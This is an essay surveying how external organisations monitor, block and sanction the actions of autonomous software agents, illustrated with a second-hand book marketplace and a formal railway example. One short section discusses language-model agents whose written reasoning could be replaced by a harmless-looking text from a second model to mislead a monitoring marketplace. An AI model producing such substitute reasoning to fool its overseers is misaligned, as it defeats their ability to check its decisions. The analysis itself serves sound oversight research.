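# Regulating autonomous agents from outside: organisations that monitor, mediate and block interactions

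## Open agent systems and the organisation as a separate component

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs, called agents, that each make their own decisions and interact in a shared setting. When the agents come from different makers, whoever runs the system cannot be sure how each one works and needs another way to keep order. One approach, which researchers have developed since the 1990s, is to put the rules in a separate software component called the organisation (some authors say "institution"). The organisation has access only to the agents' messages and actions. It checks these against the rules and blocks or penalises any that break them.

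One example is an online marketplace for second-hand books, run by a single company. A few of the traders are people, but most are programs written by different firms. One program buys cheap textbooks, another sells the stock of closed bookshops, and a third does both. Each trader is an agent, meaning that it has its own purpose and chooses its actions to pursue it.

*Norms for Distributed Organizations* (Testerink, 2012) defines the environment as everything that influences the agents or that the agents influence. Here that means the listings, stock records, account balances and payment system. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) calls such things artefacts, meaning resources and tools that agents use and that have no autonomy. Whoever designs the environment already has some power over the agents. If the site offers no operation for changing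 another trader's balance, no trader can change it, however that trader is programmed. But the operator cannot prevent late payment this way, because paying late uses the same operation as paying on time.

The marketplace is also an open system, meaning that agents built by unknown or independent parties may enter and leave it. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) notes that in many open systems an agent can leave and rejoin under a different identity. A trader that the site has barred may therefore return with a new name and a clean record.

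A norm is a rule stating what agents must, may or must not do, or which situations must or must not arise. In *A Framework for Normative MultiAgent Organisations* (Boissier and Hübner, 2009), a norm also has a condition that determines when it is active and a deadline for fulfilling it. "A buyer who has received a book must pay for it by the fifth day" has both. Some norms concern actions ("no seller may withdraw a listing after a buyer has accepted it") and others concern situations ("no account may fall below zero"). A norm that prohibits a situation applies however that situation arises, which is useful when the rule's author cannot foresee every way it could happen.

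Norms usually attach to roles such as buyer, seller or auctioneer, and an agent becomes subject to a role's norms when it takes on that role. In an open system there is hardly an alternative, because the rule-writer does not know which agents will join. Roles can also exclude one another. *Orwell's Nightmare for Agents?* (Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer, 2009) gives the example of a conference system in which no reviewer may also be an author. The marketplace might likewise forbid sellers to bid in their own auctions.

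### Rules inside the agents, rules beside them

There are two places to put such norms. In agent-centred design, programmers build them into each agent, so the textbook-buying program contains the instruction to pay by day five. Testerink describes two early design methods, Gaia and Prometheus, that work this way. The designers first work out what the whole system is for and what resources it has, then settle its structure and the types of agent in it, and finally translate that structure into the programs of the individual agents. Testerink notes that this makes it easy to show an outsider how the agents bring about the overall goals, and that the agents are unlikely to do anything unexpected. However, if the design changes, the designers may have to change a very large number of agents. The book marketplace has a more basic problem, because the site's operator did not write the traders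 and has no code to change.

Organisation-centred design puts the norms in a separate component. Tinnemeier and colleagues, whose intended applications include an online marketplace, specify that the organisation can observe only the agents' actions in the environment, not their internal states.

A pair of technical terms goes with this distinction. Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, in *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, call norms endogenous when programmers integrate them into the agents' own programs, as when a manufacturer programs a self-driving car to keep to the speed limit. Norms are exogenous when additional components observe the agents and evaluate their behaviour, as road cameras do with cars. Exogenous regulation, then, is regulation from outside the agents, without access to their internals or assumptions about them. (Testerink uses the word a little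 differently, for an organisation that is clearly separate from the *environment*. Usually both separations hold, but they are separate claims, and in the language of Tinnemeier and colleagues the environment is formally a part of the organisation.)

Exogenous regulation still assumes a lot about everything outside the agents. In *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, Dastani, Grossi and colleagues explicitly assume that the organisation can observe every action the agents perform in the environment, and that the program implementing the organisation determines the effect of each action. They do not assume that the agents can reason about the norms or even have any notion of a norm. The two assumptions fit a marketplace quite well as long as trades go through the site's own software, but badly once two traders settle a deal by private e-mail.

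An agent can still take account of norms that are placed outside it. Dybalova and colleagues connect an external organisation to agents that weigh their goals against the norms and penalties, and that break a norm when complying would mean giving up something more important to them. The organisation needs no information about this weighing and treats deliberate and accidental violations the same way. Jensen (2013), in *On Programming Organization-Aware Agents*, goes further and would remove the software layer between organisation and agents, arguing that it often takes away too much of the agents' autonomy. His agents would reason about the organisation directly. This looks attractive where the agents' makers cooperate, but in the book marketplace some of them may not. Dybalova and colleagues also doubt that a system with purely internal norms can cope with violations, because it has no external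 component to detect them.

### The four tasks

Suppose that the textbook-buying program has 12 euros in its account and orders a payment of 20 euros, and that the marketplace has a norm against negative balances. The organisation has four things to do, in this order:

1. It observes the action: which agent ordered the payment, to whom, and how much.
2. It judges the action against the rules. The payment would leave the account at minus 8 euros, and the rules classify a negative balance as a violation.
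3. It decides whether the action takes effect. Under a strict rule the payment fails and the balance stays at 12 euros; under a milder one the payment goes through and the organisation charges a fee.
4. It records the result, so that later judgements can refer to it.

Designs differ in whether the organisation assesses an action before or after it takes effect. In the language of Tinnemeier and colleagues, the organisation computes the situation that the action would produce and adds it to the trace, a recorded sequence of the states so far, only if the rules tolerate it. A blocked action therefore leaves no mark in the trace, and a rule such as "suspend any trader after ten refused payments" would need a fuller record. In the loop that Dybalova and colleagues describe, the interpreter observes the actions, applies their effects to the environment and then processes the norms. This order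 is enough for imposing fines, but blocking an action requires assessing it before it takes effect.

Some violations involve no action. If a buyer fails to pay by a deadline on day five, the organisation has no action to observe, and if it only reacts to actions, it will not detect the violation until an agent does something else. Dybalova and colleagues assume a global clock, and their interpreter checks whether a deadline has passed with the obligation still unmet.

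### Messages, deeds and two kinds of fact

An organisation can observe both communicative actions, which are messages from one agent to another, and environment actions, which change the shared environment. *A Programming Approach to Monitoring Communication in an Organisational Environment* (Dastani, van der Torre and Yorke-Smith, 2012) illustrates the difference with a promise to pay and an actual payment. Its communicative actions include offering, telling, cancelling, and releasing another agent from a commitment, while a single action, "do", covers everything that agents do to the environment.

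The line between communication and environment actions depends partly on how the engineers built the system. Testerink mentions systems where agents can act only by communicating, so even a database call is a message requesting something from the database. In a marketplace like this, an order to pay would be a message to the payment system, but for the purpose of regulation it would still be an environment action because it changes a balance.

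A promise changes neither the stock nor the balances in a marketplace, but it still matters there. To describe how it matters, researchers distinguish two kinds of fact.

A brute fact is a fact about the state of the environment, for example that agent *j* has the book or that somebody has paid 20 euros for it.

A normative fact is the organisation's judgement of a situation, for example that agent *i* has committed a violation or that *i* now owes *j* a payment. Many authors call this an "institutional fact".

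A counts-as rule derives normative facts from observed, or brute, facts. In the book-sale example of Dastani, van der Torre and Yorke-Smith, agent *i* offers to pay agent *j* 20 euros by day 5 if *j* sends the book by day 2. A counts-as rule turns this offer into a conditional commitment, under which *i* owes the money if the book arrives in time. A sanction rule works in the opposite direction, from a normative judgement to a change in the environment. If *i* has not paid by day 5, a sanction rule puts *i* on a blacklist, and this listing is a brute fact that the site's software can look up.

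Balke and colleagues, in the opening chapter of Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues' book *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), use money as their example of something that exists only because a society agrees on it. Centuries ago only coins of certain metals counted as money, later some individuals' promissory notes did too, and now most money is data in computers. Its physical form changed, but its status stayed much the same. In a software organisation, the rule's author writes down what counts as what, so changing it doesn't require a slow shift in social agreement.

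In their book-sale model, Dastani, van der Torre and Yorke-Smith assume that the agents are trustworthy in the sense that they say what they believe. Nobody can check this from outside, and the assumption fits poorly with a design that otherwise leaves the agents' decision-making alone. However, the rule about offers does not seem to need it, because the message itself triggers the rule and commits even an agent that never meant to pay.

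### Blocking, sanctioning and the word "enforcement"

Blocking, which the literature mostly calls regimentation, makes a violation impossible by preventing the forbidden action from taking effect. The agent can still attempt the action, just as a computer user can try to delete a protected file without succeeding.

Sanctioning lets the violation happen, then detects it and attaches a consequence. In the book sale, the late payer can pay late but is then blacklisted.

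Alechina, Dastani and Logan, writing in Villata's journal issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), list several ways of blocking from outside: the system can ignore a violating action, undo its effects, or not pass a message on. They also count building an agent that cannot choose a violation as regimentation. Here, "blocking" means only the external kind.

The meaning of "enforcement" varies between authors. Boissier and Hübner use it in a narrow sense, for purely reactive mechanisms as the alternative to regimentation, and *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) likewise reserves it for mechanisms that respond after detection. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) uses it in a wide sense that covers both regimentation and sanctioning. Tinnemeier and colleagues use the wide sense in the abstract of one paper and the narrow sense in its body. A statement that enforcement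 preserves the agents' autonomy may therefore be true only in the narrow sense. Here the word has the wide sense and includes blocking.

### Where the ideas come from

Four lines of work supply most of the mechanisms. Naftaly Minsky's law-governed interaction comes from distributed computing and applies to any communicating components, whether or not they are agents. Research on electronic institutions produced ISLANDER, a language for specifying an institution's rules, and AMELI, a platform that runs them. The Moise family began in 2000 with a model of organisations in terms of roles, groups and goals, and grew through Moise+ into the middleware S-Moise+ and later the framework of Boissier and Hübner. The newest line consists of programming languages from Utrecht University, including 2OPL, which Tinnemeier, Dastani, Testerink and others developed around counts-as rules and sanctions. Dastani,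 Grossi and colleagues contrast their own language with two predecessors. They say that agents in ISLANDER and AMELI can never violate a norm, while S-Moise+ permits violations but has no built-in response to them. This is a competitor's description, and it soon became dated. By 2009 Boissier and Hübner had software components that detect and display unfulfilled norms, but leave agents to judge whether a sanction should follow.

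## Why regulate only external behaviour

Minsky's group and the Utrecht group defend external regulation in much the same way. Neither sets the argument out as a numbered list. Written out like that, it has four premises:

1. Anyone's agent may enter the system.
2. The organisation can therefore neither inspect an agent's internals nor assume anything about them.
3. An agent affects others only through communicative actions and environment actions.
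4. The organisation can observe those actions and determine their effects.

The conclusion is that designers should write the organisation's rules about actions and their results, and that the organisation should apply them there.

Tinnemeier and colleagues argue from the second premise that a designer who assumes nothing about how an agent works cannot assume anything about how it will behave either, which is why they want norms. Their formal definitions keep strictly to the premise, representing an agent only as a symbol that can perform an action, send a message or receive one. The definitions don't specify the agent's state before or after these events, so they cover both a ten-line script and an elaborate planner.

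In *Law-Governed Interaction*, Minsky and Ungureanu start from the premise that members written independently by different organisations have little reason to trust one another to follow a policy unless something compels them all to. They therefore treat members only as sources and targets of messages, so a member may equally be a person at a web browser. In one of their examples, members share a database and each has a budget of queries. Each query uses one unit, and a member with an empty budget cannot send one. Enforcing this limit does not require knowing whether the member needed the answer. Minsky and Ungureanu acknowledge that no such law can govern an agent's internal behaviour, however important that behaviour may be.

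### Checking agents before they enter

Few systems are open to everyone. The operator of the book marketplace could require certification, admitting only trading programs that pass an inspection. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) show how such an inspection might use model checking, a technique that automatically verifies whether a system with finitely many states meets a specification of its behaviour over time. Their specification is the official meaning of each type of message, given as conditions that must hold before and after an agent sends such a message.

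A successful check of this kind would tell the operator more than observation can, because a proof covers everything the agent could do, at least within the model, while a year of honest trading shows only that the agent has not broken a rule so far. But the operator needs the program or a faithful model of it, and a firm whose income depends on its trading strategy may refuse to hand that over. The operator also needs to know that the program now trading is the one that passed the check. If the agent runs on its maker's own server, the maker can replace it without anyone at the marketplace noticing. Certification therefore seems workable mainly where the operator, or somebody the operator trusts, also runs the agents. That is a reasonable way to run a marketplace, but it gives up much of the openness that the argument started from.

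Minsky and Ungureanu also use certification. Where they expect malicious members, they want an authority to certify the controllers, which are the trusted components that handle the members' messages. A group may also ask a newcomer for a password, but nobody examines the newcomer's code. Certifying generic controllers is much less work than certifying the traders' programs, which are all different.

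### Agents that reason about norms

Another reply to the second premise is that agents could apply the rules to themselves. Some already do, by weighing norms and penalties against their goals. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, call these agents norm-aware and present N-2APL, a language for programming them. N-2APL extends 2APL, in which a programmer describes an agent by its beliefs, goals and plans.

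In their design the organisation informs an agent of each new obligation by sending it an event with four parts:

obligation(*i*, *o*, *d*, *s*)

Agent *i* is obliged to bring about situation *o* before deadline *d*. If it fails, the organisation changes the environment by imposing sanction *s*. The agent adopts *o* as a goal with deadline *d* and treats it as equal in importance to avoiding *s*. Alechina and colleagues do not assume that the agent sees any value in *o* itself. The programmer ranks the goals and sanctions, and the agent uses this ranking when it cannot achieve every goal and avoid every sanction.

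The agent then has to work out what it can have, which is a scheduling problem. Each plan comes with a fixed duration. The agent can finish a plan in time only if

next start + total duration − time already spent ≤ deadline.

Some plans also exclude each other. In the running example, an agent reviews papers for a conference, and each review demands its undivided attention. Suppose that at noon the agent owes a three-hour review due at 17:00 and a four-hour review due at 18:00. Whichever it writes second will be finished at 19:00 at the earliest, after both deadlines. So it writes the review whose omission would bring the worse sanction and drops the other. For prohibitions, the agent compares the forbidden situation with the expected effects of each plan.

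An agent that learns of a rule before it acts can take it into account when planning, and a threatened fine can influence its choice. An organisation cannot achieve this only by watching. In the combined system of Dybalova and colleagues, the organisation passes each new obligation or prohibition to the agents through a shared data store. They applied it to a game called GeoSense, where a norm can forbid a truck from entering an area and the penalty for a violation is 500 points.

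But whether the truck stays out depends on the ranking. Alechina and colleagues describe a "social" agent, which ranks all its obligations above its goals, and a "selfish" agent, which does the reverse. Both are norm-aware and work as designed. The ranking is ordinal, so an agent prefers achieving one higher-ranked goal to avoiding any number of lower-ranked sanctions. If reaching the forbidden area ranks above losing 500 points, the truck will go in, even after ten such fines. Alechina and colleagues need this assumption because without it the agent's deliberation becomes intractable. The organisation cannot see the ranking, so it could not infer that an agent would comply even if it knew that the agent ran on N-2APL.

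Assumptions about how agents reason can also limit the norms an organisation can use. Dybalova and colleagues restrict norms to keep the agents' reasoning tractable. For example, prohibitions can't expire, and each sanction must be a single simple fact. An organisation that makes no such assumptions doesn't need these restrictions.

Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, propose that agents enforce the rules on each other. They argue that a central authority becomes impractical in large distributed systems and usually relies on blocking, which limits the agents' autonomy. In their example, an agent called alice has three seconds to fulfil an obligation. If alice fails and there is no emergency, the sanction is a fine, which another agent, bob, must impose within two seconds if a further condition holds. If bob fails to do so,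 the sanction is bob's removal from the system.

This changes who applies the rules, but bob still responds to what alice did or failed to do. Somebody also has to remove bob. If a third agent does this, it may fail too, and the sequence can only end with an agent that everybody trusts or a component outside the agents' control. Minsky and Ungureanu share the fair worry about scale and address it by distributing the external controllers, so it is not much of a reason to move enforcement into the agents.

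### Reasoning text in language-model agents

Many agents built on language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. This looks like a counterexample to the premise that nobody can inspect an agent's internals.

The reasoning an agent writes out partly shows its owner how it makes decisions. The owner can store the text, compare it with what the agent did, and run the agent again with a changed input to see whether the reasoning changes. If a bookselling agent writes that buyers rarely check the edition, its owner learns something that sales records would not show.

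The marketplace, by contrast, receives only what the owner's software transmits. If it requires a written reason with every listing, an honest owner will forward the agent's reasoning, but a dishonest one can have a second model write something harmless instead. Both texts will look plausible, and the marketplace cannot tell which one played any part in a decision. The requirement in effect creates a new type of message, so it is still a rule about what agents send, like the others. It can still be useful, because the marketplace can keep the text as evidence and penalise a seller whose later actions contradict it.

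A model provider could digitally sign the text and send it directly to the marketplace. If the marketplace trusts the provider, it would then know where the text came from, but not whether the text is a complete and accurate account of what led to the action. The owner could not tell either. Human traders and conventional programs would have no such text to send, so a marketplace that admits them could not make its rules depend on it.

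### Actions and their effects

The third premise, that agents affect each other only through messages and environment actions, is true by definition in the formal models, but engineers have to make it true in a running system. A member that floods a shared database with queries harms the others through the number of its messages, whatever they contain, and a rule can count those. Two agents on the same computer are harder to regulate because one can slow the other down just by using the processor, and this won't appear in a record of messages and trades. The problem hardly matters where the traders run on their own machines.

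The fourth premise depends on what produces the effects of actions. In the programming language of Tinnemeier and colleagues, the organisation's own program produces them. It has an entry for each action, listing the facts that must hold before it and those that hold after it. In their railway example, an agent may embark if it is on the platform and not in the train, and afterwards it is in the train and not on the platform. The organisation does not need to predict this result, because embarking has whatever effect the entry specifies.

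A payment through the marketplace works the same way, but a parcel doesn't. The site can record that a seller has marked a book as sent, but its only evidence of what was in the parcel is the buyer's message, if the buyer sends one. This incomplete observation weakens the fourth premise.

### Two sellers with the same trace

Even if observation were perfect and agents had no hidden ways of affecting each other, the organisation could not apply some norms.

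Two sellers each advertise a chemistry textbook as the fifth edition. Each sends its buyer the fourth edition and gives a refund when the buyer complains. Seller A took the edition number from a faulty catalogue. Seller B's maker programmed it to describe old editions as new ones and to refund only buyers who notice. Apart from the sellers' names, the two traces are identical, including the wording and timing of the messages.

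The organisation's verdict is a function *J*(*t*) of the trace *t*. If sellers A and B produce the same trace, then *J*(*t*(A)) = *J*(*t*(B)), whatever the rules are and however they are programmed. An organisation of this kind therefore cannot apply a norm that ought to acquit one of these sellers and convict the other.

A norm of sincerity, such as "no seller may assert what it believes to be false", is one of these. So is any norm about intent, such as a ban on attempts to deceive or a heavier penalty for deliberate fraud.

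An organisation can detect some negligence from outside, because some kinds of care are visible. If agents selling books look up editions through the marketplace's own software, the organisation can require a lookup before every listing, and its record of interactions will show when a seller skips one. The organisation cannot observe the care an agent takes internally, such as whether the agent compared the result of the lookup with the book in stock.

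Rule-writers can often replace a norm about the mind with one about results. For example, they can specify that listing a book as a "fifth edition" commits the seller to deliver the fifth edition. Both sellers have then broken a commitment and owe the same compensation. This seems right from the buyers' point of view, since their loss is the same, but it is harder on seller A, whose maker acted in good faith, and probably too lenient towards seller B. The new norm can also miss failed attempts to deceive, though a marketplace can probably tolerate that. If seller B advertises what it takes to be a fourth edition as a fifth, and the book turns out to be a fifth, B has tried to deceive the buyer but has kept its commitment.

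More data would help, but only up to a point. Over several hundred sales, a faulty catalogue will usually produce errors in both directions, while seller B's errors will all favour seller B. The organisation could suspend any seller whose errors are so one-sided, but this is still a rule about a pattern, and it would suspend an innocent seller whose catalogue errors all happened to run one way. Human courts also infer intent from outward evidence, but they can ask for letters, witnesses and the source code as well. The thought experiment therefore shows that punishing intent requires evidence from outside the trace, not that intent is unknowable.

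Minsky and Ungureanu distinguish inadvertent violations, which come from a bug or from ignorance of the law, from malicious ones. In their system, the distinction affects how well engineers must protect the controllers, for example with digital signatures. It does not affect the decision on an individual message, which depends on the event and the data the controller holds about the agent.

### Beliefs or commitments as the meaning of a message

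Researchers on agent communication had a very similar dispute about what a message means. The early standard languages for agents, KQML and the one from the standards body FIPA, defined messages by the mental states of the agents involved. An agent used "inform" correctly only if it believed what it said, so an outside observer couldn't determine whether it had followed the standard. Singh (1999) objects in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that such definitions do not suit most multi-agent applications, because nobody can uniformly determine the beliefs and intentions of agents with different designs.

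The definitions also caused trouble for honest agents. Arcol, a language from France Télécom that strongly influenced FIPA's standard, allowed an agent to inform another only of something the other did not already believe. A seller that ended a negotiation by repeating the agreed price would have broken this rule.

The alternative is to define a message by the public commitment it creates, as the book-sale example did with the offer to pay 20 euros. An observer can then compare the commitment with what happens next. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013) collects position statements and replies from nine researchers who had worked on the question. All nine accepted that communication in open systems needs a social definition and that FIPA's mental one is unsuitable there. Around 2002, FIPA asked for proposals based on publicly accessible factors,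 and two of the nine, Jones and Colombetti, responded. A few years later, FIPA still adopted the mental approach as its standard.

The nine disagreed about how much commitments can do. Dignum argued that knowing what an agent has committed itself to does not tell anyone how it will behave, so some institution must still connect the two. Chopra replied that commitments are meant to establish what others may expect, not to predict behaviour. They let an observer tell when an agent has failed to comply, and what happens after that is a separate matter. Chopra's answer seems sufficient for an external organisation, which has already given up on predicting what agents will do.

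Bentahar raises a stronger objection, that an agent can fulfil all its commitments and still have used forbidden means or broken a rule it never committed to. For example, a seller might deliver a stolen copy of the promised book on time. An organisation that checks only for open commitments would miss this, so it also needs norms about actions.

Jones and Artikis doubt that commitment is the right concept for plain statements. They compare a statement with the remark that the meat ought to be ready because it has been in the oven for 90 minutes. Here "ought" describes what should be the case if all is in order, and nobody has promised anything. On this view, "this is the fifth edition" is a signal that should be reliable, and a false one fails in its function even if the seller took on no obligation. They also point to research on animal signals, where a false alarm does the same harm to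 those who respond whether or not the animal that raised it can form an intention. Singh replies in Chopra and colleagues that Jones and Artikis considered only commitments to do something, and that there are also commitments to the truth of what one has said.

If a false listing in the marketplace breaks a commitment, the seller owes the buyer something. If the listing is merely an unreliable signal, the natural response is to warn other buyers, and compensation would need a separate rule. Either way, the organisation can act on the listing and the delivered book without deciding what the seller believed.

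## Judging an action before it takes effect

An organisation that considers only agents' actions and their results needs an exact procedure for judging them. Tinnemeier and colleagues define one as a programming language. Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer named this language ORWELL in *Model Checking Normative Agent Organisations*.

### What a program contains

The running example is a simulated railway in which agents play the passengers. At every moment the organisation has a state

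Ω = ⟨*B*, *N*⟩

in which *B* is a set of brute facts and *N* a set of normative facts. The brute fact `in_train(i)` means that agent *i* is in the train. The normative fact `viol_tt(i)` means that *i* is violating the rule about tickets on trains. A minus sign marks a negative fact, so `−ticket(i)` records that *i* has no ticket. The language also has ordinary negation: `¬ticket(i)` is true whenever *B* simply doesn't contain `ticket(i)`.

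A programmer writes effect rules, counts-as rules and sanctioning rules. The effect rule for embarking is:

```
{at_platform(i), −in_train(i)}  embark  {−at_platform(i), in_train(i)}
```

The railway has two counts-as rules, one for passengers on the platform without a ticket and one for passengers in the train without a ticket:

```
now(at_platform(i) ∧ −ticket(i))  ⇒  viol_tp(i)
now(in_train(i) ∧ −ticket(i))     ⇒  viol_tt(i)
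```

Its sanctioning rules impose fines of 10 and 50 credits for these violations:

```
viol_tp(i)  ⇒  fined10(i)
viol_tt(i)  ⇒  fined50(i)
```

A sanctioning rule cannot refer to the environment directly, so if children should pay a smaller fine, a counts-as rule has to produce a separate violation for them. A sanctioning rule can also add a reward.

The language reserves the normative fact `viol⊥` for situations that the organisation must never allow. A counts-as rule that produces `viol⊥` is a blocking rule, and it needs no sanction because the action that would trigger it never takes effect. Rules can also refer to actions and roles through the facts `done(i, β)`, which means that agent *i* has just performed action β, and `rea(i, ρ)`, which means that agent *i* currently plays role ρ.

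### Conditions about the past

The trace, which Tinnemeier and colleagues also call the history, has the form Ω₀ Ω₁ … Ωₙ, where Ωₙ is the present. The conditions of counts-as rules can refer to this history through temporal-logic operators. X φ means that φ holds in the next state, F φ that it holds in this state or a later one, and φ U ψ that φ holds until ψ does. These operators usually describe possible futures, but here the organisation evaluates every condition from Ω₀ onwards and the history ends at the present, so F φ means that φ has held at some point so far.

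Many rules concern only the present, and these use the abbreviation now(φ). Tinnemeier and colleagues define it as F(φ ∧ X⊥), where ⊥ is a contradiction. X⊥ is meant to be true only in the last state. But their definition of X requires a next state, and no state satisfies a contradiction, so X⊥ is false everywhere. Under the literal definition, the railway therefore never fines anybody. This is only a slip of notation. If X⊥ is replaced with ¬X⊤, where ⊤ is always true, the two ticket rules work as intended, because ¬X⊤ is true exactly when there is no next state.

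### The transition rule

Suppose that agent *i* tries to embark. The organisation then goes through five steps:

1. It checks that the precondition of the effect rule holds in the current state. If it doesn't, the action cannot happen.
2. It computes a candidate for the next state. The new brute facts replace any that contradict them, `done(i, embark)` replaces the previous `done` fact, and all normative facts disappear except those about roles.
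3. It puts the candidate at the end of the history and applies every counts-as rule whose condition holds. New normative facts can make further rules applicable, so it repeats this until nothing changes.
4. It applies the sanctioning rules in the same way, which adds brute facts such as fines.
5. If the result contains `viol⊥`, it refuses the action, and the history and the agent stay as they were. Otherwise the result becomes the new last state.

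Step 2 removes old verdicts because they may no longer be true. For example, a passenger who has just bought a ticket is no longer in violation. But the earlier states keep their verdicts, so a rule can still refer to past offences.

Role changes and messages go through the same judgement but have different effects. Enacting a role has no precondition and changes only the `done` fact in the environment. It also adds a `rea` fact, which lasts until the agent gives up the role. Sending a message adds only the fact `done(i, γⱼ)`, where γ is the type of message and *j* the receiver, and the next action by any agent removes it. A rule about a promise therefore has to search the history for that promise. The sender and receiver move together in a single transition, so a blocked message never reaches anyone.

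Because every action goes through the same steps, a programmer can attach rules to roles without a separate mechanism. In a conference system, authors who register after the deadline commit a violation and might be charged a higher fee, while late registration by anybody else is blocked. Tinnemeier and colleagues write "anybody else" as `−rea(i, author)`. This negative fact appears only when an agent gives up the role, and step 2 deletes it at the next action, even if that action is the registration. As printed, the rule therefore never blocks anyone. It needs `¬rea(i, author)`, which is true of every agent not recorded as an author.

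The rule against combining the roles of reviewer and author has a different limitation. It stops an agent from holding both roles at once, but not from giving up one and then taking the other. If the conference wants to prevent that too, the condition should be F(rea(i, reviewer)) ∧ F(rea(i, author)), which is true if the agent has held each role at some point in the history.

The organisation handles one action at a time, in a single place. Tinnemeier and colleagues acknowledge that this will not scale well and leave decentralised versions to future research.

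### The railway, state by state

Passenger *i* starts outside the station without a ticket. The action `enter`, from the companion paper by Dastani and colleagues, takes a passenger onto the platform with or without a ticket. Passenger *i* enters and then embarks. Another passenger, *j*, who has a ticket, then tries to enter. The last row of the table includes the blocking rule for second offences, which is explained after the table.

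| State | Action | Situation of *i* | Normative facts | New sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ω₀ | none | outside, no ticket | none | none |
| Ω₁ | *i* enters | on the platform, no ticket | `viol_tp(i)` | `fined10(i)` |
| Ω₂ | *i* embarks | in the train, no ticket | `viol_tt(i)` | `fined50(i)` |
| Candidate for Ω₃ | *j* enters | in the train, no ticket | `viol_tt(i)`, `viol⊥` | none, because the organisation refuses the action |

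By Ω₂, passenger *i* has two fines totalling 60 credits. The fines are facts in a set, which cannot contain the same fact twice. While *i* rides without a ticket, every action by any passenger makes the organisation derive `viol_tt(i)` and `fined50(i)` again, but nothing changes because the fine is already there. This conveniently prevents repeated fines during a single ride, but *i* also gets no additional fine for a later ride without a ticket unless some action, such as paying, has removed the old one.

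Tinnemeier and colleagues want the railway to tolerate one ride without a ticket and to prevent the next. Their rule is:

```
F(viol_tt(i) ∧ X F(in_train(i) ∧ −ticket(i)))  ⇒  viol⊥
```

A situation is forbidden if passenger *i* is on the train without a ticket and was in violation on a train in an earlier state. The paper compares this to a gate in front of the train that stays closed when such a passenger tries to board again.

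The rule has no effect in Ω₂, because no later state exists yet. The problem arises when *j* tries to enter the platform while *i* is still in the train without a ticket. The candidate for Ω₃ is a later state than Ω₂, and both `in_train(i)` and `−ticket(i)` are true in it. The rule's condition therefore holds, so the organisation derives `viol⊥` and blocks *j* from entering, although *j* has a ticket and *i* is still on its first ride.

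The same happens to every other action that leaves *i* where it is without a ticket, including messages between passengers who have nothing to do with *i*. The whole railway therefore stops until *i* gets off or obtains a ticket.

The rule describes a situation that can last for many steps, whereas the second offence is a single event, the boarding. Adding `done(i, embark)` limits the rule to that event:

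```
F(viol_tt(i) ∧ X F(done(i, embark) ∧ in_train(i) ∧ −ticket(i)))  ⇒  viol⊥
```

When *j* enters, the `done` fact in the candidate state is `done(j, enter)`, so the rule does not apply and *j* gets in. If *i* later leaves the train and tries to board again without a ticket, the candidate state contains `done(i, embark)` and the organisation refuses the action. It doesn't add the refused state to the history, so the attempt doesn't affect what other passengers can do later.

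The repaired rule misses one case, in which a passenger with an earlier offence boards with a ticket and then gives it away during the ride. A programmer can also block this by describing the change of state instead of the action. The rule would then cover any case after the first offence where a state in which *i* is not travelling without a ticket is followed immediately by one in which *i* is. If a thief's action would cause that change, the organisation would block the theft, which seems right.

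Blocking rules in this language should generally apply only to the step that creates the forbidden situation. A plain ban on being on the train without a ticket meets this requirement, as long as nobody starts out in that situation, because the organisation blocks the first step into it. The second-offence rule does not meet it, because it allows the situation once and then forbids it while it is still going on.

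Another rule has a milder form of the same problem. In a variant of the railway, passengers may buy tickets on board, and the violation is leaving the train without ever having bought one. Tinnemeier and colleagues express this with the until operator: *i* was in the train, has had no ticket from then until now, and is now off the train. As they say, the organisation detects the violation when the passenger leaves. But the condition remains true afterwards, so each action by anyone produces the verdict again for as long as *i* has no ticket. This does little harm with a single `fined50(i)` fact, but a rule that counted violations would count too many.

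### When the judgement settles

Step 3 applies the counts-as rules until the state stops changing, which assumes that it eventually does. The result is called the closure of the state under the rules. Tinnemeier and colleagues refer to Dastani and colleagues for the three conditions under which it exists. The set of rules must be finite, each rule condition must have exactly one set of consequences, and two rules may have contradictory consequences only if their conditions contradict each other.

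Dastani and colleagues prove nothing about the later language, and there the conditions are not enough. In their own version, the closure only adds facts. A badly written set of rules can make the normative state inconsistent, but with finitely many possible facts the process has to stop. The 2009 language overwrites instead, so adding `−q` removes `q`. Consider these two rules:

```
now(¬q)  ⇒  q
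now(q)   ⇒  −q
```

The two rules satisfy all three conditions, since `q` and `¬q` cannot both hold. If `q` is missing at the start, the organisation adds it. The other rule then applies and replaces `q` with `−q`. Since `q` is missing again, the organisation adds it back, and the cycle repeats for ever. One way to exclude such loops is to forbid rules whose conditions depend, directly or through other rules, on the absence of the facts they produce or remove.

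A different problem arises when facts can contain other facts. Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues (2009), in *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the language of the companion paper with variables and nested terms. If failing to report a violation is itself a violation, then failing to report that failure is one too, and the list of violations never ends. Aştefănoaei and colleagues suggest either forbidding nested terms or requiring every counts-as rule to have at least one brute fact in its condition and the same variables on both sides.

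This second proposal is not quite strict enough. Under one possible rule, if *y* is at the station and *x* is a violation, then *y*'s failure to report *x* is a violation. This rule has a brute fact in its condition and the variables *x* and *y* on both sides, yet it produces the same endless list. Requiring every variable to occur in one of the brute facts would solve the problem, because the state contains only finitely many brute facts and the counts-as rules don't add any.

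### Penalties that cause violations

The organisation adds sanctions in step 4, after applying the counts-as rules. Aştefănoaei and colleagues give the example of a driver who runs a red light. The fine comes out of the driver's account automatically and pushes it below the bank's limit, which violates the bank's rules and carries a fee. The organisation does not detect the overdraft in that step. Aştefănoaei and colleagues conclude that the driver never has to pay the fee, but this seems too strong. By their definitions, the overdraft remains in the environment, so the organisation will detect it at the next action by any agent, unless somebody has paid money in by then.

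The delay is more serious for blocking rules. If the rules forbid overdrafts outright, a fine can still cause one after the organisation has derived all its verdicts. The overdraft then enters the history without `viol⊥`. At the next action the organisation does derive `viol⊥`, and it refuses any action that leaves the account overdrawn, whoever attempts it. This causes the same standstill as in the railway example.

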